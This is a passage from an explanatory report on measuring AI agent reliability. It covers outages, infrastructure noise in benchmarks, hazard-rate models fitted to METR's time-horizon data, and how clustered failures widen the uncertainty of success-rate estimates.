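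Another of the changes caused errors to persist within a run. On 26 March, Anthropic began deleting the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, but it did so on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, according to Anthropic's account as quoted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026). One long pause could therefore affect every action in the rest of the session. The model itself hadn't changed, so a tester who recorded only its name and version could not have explained the worse results.

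Outages are easier to notice, but they can also affect the models a developer planned to use as backups. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), a page on an independent status tracker, records 78 minutes of problems in which Anthropic reported elevated errors for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other Claude models. An agent that switched from one Claude model to another during that time could have run into the same fault. The tracker's most severe rating was that some users were reporting problems, so this wasn't a complete outage.

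Even a model from another company may share a weakness with the first. RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) reports that all three services had trouble on the same morning, while Microsoft's Azure cloud was also having outages. If three services were each down 2% of the time and their outages were independent, all three would be down together for only about four minutes a year. The overlap is suspicious, but the report only speculates that Azure was the cause, and one morning isn't enough to estimate how often such overlaps happen.

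### Success rates in a production log

Aident AI's log covers 4,187 calls that customers' agents made through its software to 32 outside services over 13 days in August 2026. The service reported completing the action in 78.3% of calls, which the log counts as successes. The agent may still have chosen the wrong action or failed at the task as a whole.

Over 13 days, the daily success rate ranged from 52.2% to 94.5%. If calls had succeeded independently at the average rate, a day with the average volume of 322 calls would usually have had a success rate between 74% and 83%. Aident AI warns that the worst days also had fewer calls, which makes extreme rates more likely. But a rate of 52.2% requires at least 23 calls, and a rate of 94.5% requires at least 55. Even at those minimum volumes, chance would produce a day that bad only about once in 200 days and a day that good about once in 1,000,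 so seeing both within 13 days would be very unlikely.

This is good evidence that failures clustered on particular days, but we can't tell why from the log. A service may have been down, or one customer with a misconfigured agent may have made most of the calls on a quiet day. Aident AI doesn't publish success rates for individual services or customers, so nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart.

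The recorded causes suggest that at least some failures were persistent. Of the 910 failed calls, 131 failed because the customer had run out of credit, had not connected the necessary service or had not approved a risky action. An agent that repeats such a call will fail every time until someone pays, connects the service or gives approval. Aident AI classed another 770 failures as "action errors", which could include brief network faults and requests that could never have worked.

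There is little published evidence from deployment. Aident AI's log covers less than two weeks at one vendor, and Anthropic's account of 2025 reports numbers of requests and users, not completed tasks. Status trackers show when a service had problems but not what happened to the agents using it. None of these sources gives failure rates for individual tools, so none can show how strongly failures on the same tool are correlated in real use.

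### Faults in the test infrastructure

Faults in the servers, networks and outside software that a benchmark run depends on can change an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six different limits on computing resources. When the system stopped any program that exceeded the recommended resources, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. The share fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% without limits.

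Removing those errors didn't measurably improve the success rate until the resources exceeded three times the recommended amount, because most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Crashes and wrong answers tended to occur on the same tasks. If the errors had struck tasks at random, removing them would have rescued many runs that were going well. With no limits, the success rate was six percentage points higher than under the strictest limits, partly because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory.

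Anthropic's engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. They haven't measured this effect.

Some benchmark tasks break when software they rely on changes after release, and from then on they may fail for every agent. Others have flawed instructions or checks. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting the defects raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points and left their ranking almost unchanged. The effect of changed software alone is unknown. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since reset the resource limits using Anthropic's method, and they report fewer timeouts and errors in version 4.0 than in version 3.0.

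Usage limits can also distort a reliability estimate. In a pilot for their main study, Khanal and colleagues ran three of the models they tested on free access, which had a daily request limit. The models hit the limit after the short tasks but before the long ones. Since the agents did better on short tasks, this inflated their apparent success rate by up to 15%.

Suppose an agent completes 90 of 100 short tasks and would complete 50 of 100 long ones, for a true success rate of 70%. If its quota runs out halfway through the long tasks, a tester who ignores the missing runs will measure 115 successes out of 150, or 77%. A tester who counts them as failures will get 58%. Both figures misstate the agent's ability, though the lower one may match what a customer would experience under the same quota.

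Khanal and colleagues also lost access to two Llama 4 models because the single hosting company they relied on ran short of capacity. They replaced the affected models with paid versions or with models available from many hosts, and the main study then ran without infrastructure failures. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how often such failures would interrupt a deployed agent.

### Runs launched together

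If conditions at launch affect results, two runs of a task that start at about the same time should agree more often than two that start on different days. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this on two public releases of METR's data, called TH1.0 and TH1.1. Zhao grouped runs into batches by start time, beginning a new batch wherever there was a gap of an hour. For tasks with runs both in the same batch and in different ones, Zhao then calculated

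excess correlation = (S − D) / (p − D)

Here S is how often two runs from the same batch both succeed, D is how often two runs from different batches both succeed, and p is how often a single run succeeds, each averaged over tasks. The result is 0 if launching runs together makes no difference and 1 if runs in the same batch always have the same outcome.

| Data release | Excess correlation | 95% interval |
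|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | 0.008 | −0.111 to 0.120 |
| TH1.1 | −0.037 | −0.182 to 0.087 |

Both estimates are close to zero. Taken at face value, the intervals rule out a large average effect of launch time, so shared conditions at launch are unlikely to explain much of the agreement between METR's repeated runs. The runs more plausibly agree because some tasks are reliably easy for the agents and others are reliably hard.

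However, the test would probably have missed a modest effect. In Zhao's simulations, a true excess correlation of 0.1 produced a significant result only 5% to 13% of the time, little better than the 5% expected from false alarms. For the strongest models in TH1.0, the interval runs from −0.427 to 0.819, so the data give almost no information about them. The two releases also share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second result isn't an independent confirmation of the first.

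Outages may still do harm that this result doesn't capture. Zhao's main analysis leaves out runs that METR flagged as ending in a fatal error, and these may include many that an outage stopped. A rare outage could also be hard to detect in the remaining runs. If an agent otherwise completes a task half the time, an outage that ruins 2% of batches would add only about 0.02 to the correlation, though it would stand out more on tasks the agent otherwise always completes. A fault that lasts for months, such as a wrong description of a tool's parameters, affects every batch equally and so cancels out of the comparison.

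## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on?

Nobody has yet shown whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and in early 2026 two analysts concluded from the shape of the decline that the risk falls. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks gives the same shape even when the risk stays constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help to separate the two explanations. They offer no support for a falling risk and some for a rising one, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. All of this evidence comes from METR's benchmark, not from deployment.

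Whether the risk rises or falls affects whether it helps to split a long job into short ones and start a fresh agent for each. If the risk rises because a growing history degrades the agent's work, splitting should help. If the risk is constant, splitting makes no difference. If it falls because agents make most of their mistakes while getting started, splitting does harm.

### METR's time horizon

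METR measures a task's length in human time, not by how long the agent takes. Each model typically attempts a task eight times, and every run counts simply as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the human time, and h is the model's *50% time horizon*, the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic because it is an S-shaped logistic curve when t is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

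The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. Together, these horizons correspond to a β of about 0.6.

The curve compares tasks of different lengths. It doesn't follow any single run, and a pass or fail at the end doesn't show when the agent went wrong. Analysts therefore have to infer how the risk changes during a task.

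### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, given that it hasn't failed already. Its hazard is then constant, and

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is now a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

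Ord's curve is the product estimate in continuous form. If an agent gets through each human-minute with probability p, it gets through t minutes with probability pᵗ, which matches Ord's curve when p = 2^(−1/h). A half-life of 59 minutes means p is 98.8%. The refund agent that gets 95% of its actions right has a half-life of 13.5 actions, so its chance of getting all 20 actions right is 2^(−20/13.5), the same 36% as before. Ord's curve also rests on the product estimate's assumptions, including that one hazard applies to every task.

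A constant-hazard curve fitted METR's early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A constant hazard puts the 80% horizon at 32% of that, or 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord compared constant-hazard curves with METR's by eye for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall, with one parameter fewer. Ord called the results "merely suggestive".

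Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, compared with a predicted 6% or so. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human data combine people of different abilities, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant hazard. He adds in a footnote that differences between tasks could also slow the decline for AI agents.

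### The case for a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which survival statisticians use when a hazard may change over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The scale s stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. For example, κ is above 1 for machine parts that wear out and below 1 for things that fail mostly at the start, such as new equipment with manufacturing defects.

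Every model Hamilton tested had a κ below 1. Leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and people had a κ of about 0.37. With κ at 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. An agent with this κ completes 35% of tasks at twice its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On short tasks it does worse than it would under a constant hazard, completing 84% rather than 93% at a tenth of the horizon.

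Hamilton concluded that agents get better as they go, and that people improve more. Stronger models had lower hazards overall, but κ had no clear relation to a model's size or accuracy. Hamilton cautions that the data are limited and that errors in the two parameters are correlated.

These results led Ord to write in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wasn't decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

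That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model attempted tasks from the same collection, and anything about the collection that lowers κ will lower it for all of them. The lower κ for people doesn't show that they recover better, either. The human curve mixes people as well as tasks, which should lower κ even if nobody's hazard falls.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

The refund agent seemed to improve during a run only because awkward requests failed early and were no longer counted. The same effect can appear when comparing tasks of different lengths. Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 160 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task.

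| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | One run succeeds, all tasks | Two runs both succeed, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
| 20 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 40 minutes | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
| 80 minutes | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |
| 160 minutes | 50% | 0% | 25% | 13% |

The overall success rate is 73% at 10 minutes, 58% at 20, 45% at 40 and 36% at 80. If the 73% came from a single constant hazard, the later rates would be 53%, 28% and 8%. The risk of failure in each ten-minute stretch is always 4% on an easy task and 50% on a hard one. An analyst who saw only the overall success rates would estimate a 27% risk in the first ten minutes and a 5% risk between minutes 70 and 80, and might wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they work.

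Survival statisticians call such unobserved differences *frailty*. Demographers have long known that the frailest members of a population die first, which makes the survivors appear to have become safer.

Zhao made the argument precise for METR's curves in November 2026. Whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can reproduce METR's log-logistic curve exactly. Mixtures of tasks with falling or rising hazards often can too. Here k is the Weibull shape within each task (not the number of runs, as in pass^k), and κ is the shape of the curve fitted across tasks. In Zhao's model, a curve with slope β is compatible with every k from β upwards, and a fitted Weibull curve with every k from κ upwards. Hamilton's estimates therefore set only a lower limit on k, and a κ of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard within each task that falls, stays constant or rises.

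Zhao also simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty. A Weibull fit to one run per task gave a κ of 0.53, slightly lower than Hamilton's figures for leading models. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the competing explanations, because they predict identical curves.

A manager who wants to know how often an agent will complete a randomly chosen one-hour task of METR's kind can read the answer from the curve without knowing what causes the decline. The cause matters when the manager wants to change how the agent works, for example by splitting tasks or restarting runs.

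### How repeated runs help

The last two columns of the table match in every row. For example, an agent has a 58% chance of completing a 10-minute task in both of two runs, and the same chance of completing a 20-minute task in one run. They match because, when the hazard is constant, two runs of a task expose the agent to as much risk as one run of a task twice as long.

This equality fails if the hazard rises during a task. The second half of a long task is then riskier than the first, so one run of double length is riskier than two separate runs. A single run therefore matches the risk of two before it reaches double the length. If the hazard falls, the single run has to be more than twice as long to match them.

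Zhao turns this into a formula. Suppose a task's chance of success is exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is its frailty. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of one success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long with the same frailty. Since this holds for every Z, it also holds for the average over tasks, provided that short and long tasks have the same distribution of Z. The curve for two successes is therefore the single-run curve shifted by 1/k doublings of task length. The hazard is constant if the shift is one doubling, falling if the shift is larger, and rising if it is smaller.

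The difference to detect is small. Suppose METR's curve has a β of 0.8. On tasks at the 50% horizon, two runs of the same task would then both succeed 33% of the time if k were 0.8, 36% if it were 1 (a constant hazard) and 43% if it were 2 (a hazard that rises in proportion to elapsed time).

Zhao's formula uses the Weibull shape, but a weaker version holds without it. If the average hazard up to each point in a task never increases, the shift is at least one doubling at every length.

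### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases, estimating 1/k for up to 33 models in the older release (TH1.0) and 20 in the newer (TH1.1). A 95% interval entirely above 1 would be evidence of a falling hazard, but the formal analysis found no such interval. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one, and some of the intervals include values above 1.

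The evidence for a rising hazard comes from the leading models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The safest estimates compare only runs from different batches, to avoid the effect of shared launch conditions. These estimates are available for all five leading models in TH1.0 but only five of the ten in TH1.1.

| Release | Model | Estimate of 1/k | 95% interval |
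|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| TH1.0 | o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| TH1.1 | Claude 4 Opus | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| TH1.1 | o3 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
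| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 |

All five intervals in TH1.0 and three of the five in TH1.1 lie below 1. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the risk of failure rises steeply as a task goes on. With GPT-5's TH1.1 estimate of 0.45, doubling the length of a task that it completes 90% of the time would cut its success rate to about 61%, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

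The result depends heavily on how METR obtained the human times. Nguyen and Fithian explain that 29% of the tasks in TH1.1 have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured times and compared all pairs of runs, none of the ten leading models in TH1.1 had an interval below 1. With the estimated times included, nine did. In TH1.0, keeping only the tasks with measured times reduced the count from all five models to three.

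Dropping tasks widens the intervals, but here it also moved the estimates. The median of 1/k across all models in TH1.1 rose from 0.66 to 0.78 when only the tasks with measured times were used. It was 0.98 with only the tasks with estimated times, though Zhao could calculate 1/k for just 13 models in that case. Each part of the data therefore looks closer to a constant hazard than the whole does.

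Combining tasks that have measured times with tasks that have only estimated times may have created some of the apparent rise. Zhao names this as a possible explanation but hasn't established it. According to METR's (2026) note on the limitations of time horizons, most of the longer tasks lack measured times, so the share of estimated times grows with task length. Zhao shows that such a change in the mix can distort the shift in either direction.

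The single-run curves in the older release, TH1.0, also hint at a rising hazard. No mixture of constant hazards can produce a β above 1, and in Zhao's model such a value implies that the hazard rises. The estimated β was above 1 for 15 of 32 models in TH1.0, including o3 and GPT-5, but for only one of 20 in TH1.1. Zhao gives no margins of error for β, so these counts add little evidence.

Newer models may differ. The leading models in Zhao's analysis come from the earlier part of METR's series and don't include Claude Mythos, the model with which METR's chart ended in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR (2026) also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 when it introduced TH1.1, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists as the current version.

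### What the reanalysis assumes

Zhao's argument holds only if runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If runs agree for a reason other than difficulty, the estimate of 1/k is too low and the hazard appears to rise. Comparing runs from different batches guards against shared conditions at launch, but not against a fault that lasts for months. Zhao's test for shared launch conditions found no sign of them, though the test was weak. For one leading model in TH1.1, a correlation of 0.26 between runs beyond what difficulty explains would be enough to account for the apparent rise, even if the hazard were constant.

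The spread of difficulty also has to be the same for short and long tasks. METR didn't design its tasks that way, and there is no obvious reason for a collection that runs from quick factual questions to day-long research projects to have this property. The estimates also assume that METR's log-logistic curve is correct and that the number of times METR ran a task was unrelated to its difficulty. If METR ran the harder long tasks more often, for example, the estimates could shift.

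Random error in the human times is less of a threat to the finding. Zhao shows that when recorded times scatter around the true ones, the estimate of 1/k is too high, which would hide a rise in risk rather than create a false one.

One check uses three successes instead of two. If the statistical model is right, the curve for three successes should be shifted by 1.58/k doublings, and the shifts for two and three successes should give the same k. The two estimates of k differed significantly for five of the 20 AI models in TH1.1, which is more than chance would usually produce. Only one of those five was a leading model. In TH1.0, the estimates differed significantly for three of 31 AI models, none of them among the five leading ones.

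Even if all these assumptions hold, a value of k above 1 describes risk *within* a task only if a longer task behaves like a shorter one continued, so that the first hour of a four-hour task is as risky as an entire one-hour task of matching difficulty. That might be true of processing a long list of refunds, but it is much less plausible for finding a subtle bug, which may take a person four hours because every part of it is difficult.

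Without this assumption, k above 1 could mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time. METR's data can't distinguish this from a hazard that rises as the agent works, because no task appears at more than one length. Reading the curve as a hazard can also give implausible results. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would then mean agents almost never fail between minute 2 and minute 30 of a task.

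Experiments that vary the length of the same task avoid this problem. Hou and colleagues did this with repetitive tasks and found that success fell faster than it would under a constant hazard, but their tasks were far simpler than METR's.

Zhao's paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. The two-group example is enough to show that a declining curve can come from constant hazards, so the central objection doesn't depend on the new analysis. The evidence for a rising hazard is more tentative, because it rests on many intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons, and much of it disappears in the newer release when only measured times are counted.

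### Horizons at 80% and 99%

The choice of curve has little effect on the 50% horizon, where there are plenty of successes and failures to fit, but a large effect on the task lengths at which an agent is highly reliable. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The log-logistic curve's β of 0.83 makes it as steep as the Weibull curve at the 50% point.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
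|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.83 | 1 hour 53 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds |

The longest horizon is about twice the shortest at 80% reliability and 17 times the shortest at 99%. The constant-hazard curve, which is the product estimate, gives the highest success rates for short tasks because it doesn't account for short tasks that are hard enough for agents to fail.

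Fits to real data can differ by more than this. Ord puts the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Hamilton found that the two curves fitted METR's data about equally well, each fitting better for seven models, so the data give no strong reason to prefer either. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart by failures as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

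Zhao describes a preprint that makes a similar point, Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon*, posted on Zenodo in October 2026. According to its subtitle, the 50% trend barely depends on which account of failure is right, but "every high-reliability forecast does". Mahendrakar argues that the competing hazard models describe different levels of the same data and recommends that testers report how success rates from repeated attempts are distributed across tasks.

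Even the 80% horizon is sensitive to details of the fit. In METR's note on modelling assumptions, changing the results so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, but reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved the model's results. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which makes an agent look worse on moderately short tasks and better on long ones. Some of the reasonable alternative assumptions that METR tried for recent models raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%.

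Differences between tasks also make the term "80% horizon" ambiguous. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two definitions. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which an agent completes a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length. The marginal horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For example, if an agent succeeds 99% of the time on easy tasks, 80% on typical ones and 17% on hard ones, and all three are equally common, its overall success rate is only 65%.

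For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's published figure is 15 minutes. Moss claims in the post that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because they describe typical tasks. METR staff objected in the comments that they fit their curve to all tasks of each length, so it comes closer to the marginal definition. Moss replied that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon, but still doubted that it matched the marginal one.

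A statistician who works with METR also estimated marginal horizons and got 80% figures about twice as long as METR's for recent models. The statistician thinks these results differ from Moss's probably because Moss included tasks with estimated human times. Errors in those estimates then look like real differences in difficulty, which makes the marginal horizon too short. For the same recent model, Moss's marginal estimate was about five minutes and METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Users who need to know which tasks an agent can do four times out of five can't rely on either figure to be accurate within a factor of two.

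High reliability can also be defined as repeated success. In *The reliability gap*, a preprint posted on Research Square in October 2026, Merlet Echavarría calculated the task length at which four runs in a row have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Zhao reports that the ordinary 50% horizon was on average 2.33 times as long as this in TH1.0 and 2.39 times as long in TH1.1. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon would shrink from 12 hours to about five. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and runs were independent, METR's curve for Opus 4.6 would put the length at about 45 minutes. The five-hour estimate is much longer because runs on the same task tend to succeed together.

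If the hazard were constant within each task, the four-run horizon would be exactly four times shorter. The ratios are smaller than that, and in Zhao's model they correspond to a 1/k of about 0.61 and 0.63, which means a rising hazard. This isn't independent support for Zhao's result, because it comes from the same runs and depends on the same assumptions.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Its note on limitations says that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas METR has 228 in total. Faulty tasks would also have to make up far less than 1% of the collection. If 2% of tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the instructions or scoring, even a perfect agent could score at most 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

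## How much do clustered failures widen the uncertainty of a reliability estimate?

Clustered failures can easily make the true margin of error around a success rate three times as wide as the usual formula gives. This is separate from the error in the product estimate, whose central figure is wrong however much data goes into it. Testers can avoid that error by running whole tasks and counting the successes, which gives a rate that is right on average even if failures cluster. But treating every run as independent evidence overstates the precision of that rate. The evidence here comes from benchmarks, simulations and statistical theory, not from deployment.

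### The design effect

Suppose a tester gives the refund agent 50 requests, runs each one 20 times, and finds that 900 of the 1,000 runs succeed. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. If the runs were independent, it would be √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about 88% to 92%.

Runs of the same request tend to agree, however, so they don't each bring new information. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome, m the number of runs per request and ρ the intraclass correlation. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A request has m runs and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so

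variance of successes on one request = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be mσ². The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the statistician Leslie Kish described it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. If the requests are independent of each other, the same factor applies to the whole test.

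If ρ is 0.6, which is within the range found for current models on business tasks, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4, and the 1,000 runs carry as much information as 81 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √12.4 to 3.3 points, and the interval runs from about 83% to 97%. Repeating the same 50 requests more times would hardly help, because at this ρ they can't provide more information than 83 independent runs.

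Even a low correlation can change whether a result is statistically significant. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in the notes an agent keeps for itself, used 36 facts with ten runs each and found a ρ of only 0.077, which still gives a design effect of 1.69. A difference between two kinds of run had a z-score of 1.99, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Dividing by √1.69 to account for the clustering lowers it to about 1.5.

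The design effect is 1 when each group has only one run, whatever the correlation. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correcting for clustering made almost no difference to data from Arena, where people compare two models' answers, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice. If groups differ in size, m should be the average group size weighted by the number of runs, because large groups count for more.

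The wider interval applies if the 50 requests are a sample from a larger population, such as next year's refunds. If a tester cares only about these 50, clustering makes the estimate *more* precise, with a standard error of only 0.6 points, because most of the variation is between requests and the requests won't change. That figure might be right for a claim about a fixed benchmark, but a company deciding whether to deploy the agent needs the wider interval.

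### Clustered standard errors

The design effect formula needs a value for ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought to language-model evaluations a method from the social sciences that works directly from the results. Suppose that 42 of the 50 requests succeed in all 20 runs, four succeed in ten and four in five, which makes 900 successes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall success rate from each outcome. With a rate of 0.9, each success becomes +0.1 and each failure −0.9.
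2. Add up these numbers within each request. A request that always succeeds gets +2, one with ten successes gets −8, and one with five gets −13.
3. Square each total and add the squares: 42 × 4 + 4 × 64 + 4 × 169 = 1,100.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of runs: 33.2/1,000, or 3.3 percentage points.

If runs of the same request were unrelated, the positive and negative numbers in step 2 would mostly cancel. They don't, and eight of the 50 requests account for 85% of the total in step 3.

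When every request has the same number of runs, the tester can simply average each request's runs and treat the 50 averages as the data. This gives almost exactly the same standard error. Miller recommends this for repeated answers to the same question and warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent.

Miller tried the correction on benchmark results from Anthropic's models, and it was large for some of the benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each translated into ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a ρ of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. The standard error for RACE-H, another reading test, rose by only 10%. The same calculation applies to agent tests, although they may repeat identical questions rather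 than group related ones.

Switching off the model's random sampling makes repeated runs agree more often, but the runs are then a poorer guide to how the agent would do on other requests. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, switching it off triples the part of the variance that repetition can't reduce.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that corrects for clustered results, but the paper's comparison of nine models had to treat questions as independent because only each model's overall accuracy was public. Readers can't correct the uncertainty of a published average for clustering without results for individual runs.

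Sometimes readers can't tell what a rate measures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, for which Anthropic tested 328 harmful prompts with five responses each and flagged four prompts. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the report doesn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

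### Resampling whole groups

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by simulation, which is useful for quantities whose uncertainty has no simple formula, such as a time horizon. In the refund test, each request is like a card with all 20 of its results written on it. A computer draws 50 cards at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some requests appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the success rate on the drawn cards and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95% of those rates form the interval, which runs from about 83% to 96% for the 50 requests above.

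Drawing 1,000 single runs instead would give the misleading range of 88% to 92% again, because it would break up the groups. The tester therefore has to decide which results to keep together when resampling. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* resamples whole runs, which keeps an agent's early mistake together with the later ones it caused. But the method treats the runs as independent of each other, so it doesn't account for a request that fails every time.

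METR accounts for clustering by task family as well as by task. According to its note on modelling assumptions, its software draws families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, and then attempts at each task. It also gives each task in a large family less weight and recalculates the weights for every draw. For Claude Opus 4.5, this produced a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR stresses that the error bars should be taken seriously and that the time horizon is "not precise". Nguyen and Fithian also use the 79 task families as their units when they compare METR's curve with their own.

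Resampling at every level slightly overstates the uncertainty, since the results on each card already vary by chance. In the refund example, also redrawing the runs within each request would raise the standard error only from 3.32 to 3.37 points, whereas resampling at too low a level distorts it much more.

The bootstrap and the design effect can give different effective sample sizes. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examined 25,028 records of partial reasoning on 500 questions. The design effect was 30.8, for an effective sample of 812, but resampling whole questions suggested about 1,300. Both figures are a small fraction of 25,028. The simple design effect formula is only a rough guide here because the quantity being measured depended on an estimated threshold. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* sensibly uses the design effect as a rule of thumb and bases its conclusions on the bootstrap.

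### When no run fails

If all 1,000 runs succeed, clustered standard errors and the bootstrap both give an absurd margin of error of zero, so testers need a different method. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on q is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, or about 3/n. Medical researchers use this *rule of three* when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30.

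If an agent succeeds in all of 1,000 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%. If those runs cover only 50 inputs, with 20 runs each, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given input, the repeated runs add no information and the limit rises to about 3/50, or 6%. If the agent always fails on 2% of all possible inputs, a test of 50 randomly chosen inputs will miss all of those failures 36% of the time. With 1,000 independent runs and the same 2% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is about two in a billion.

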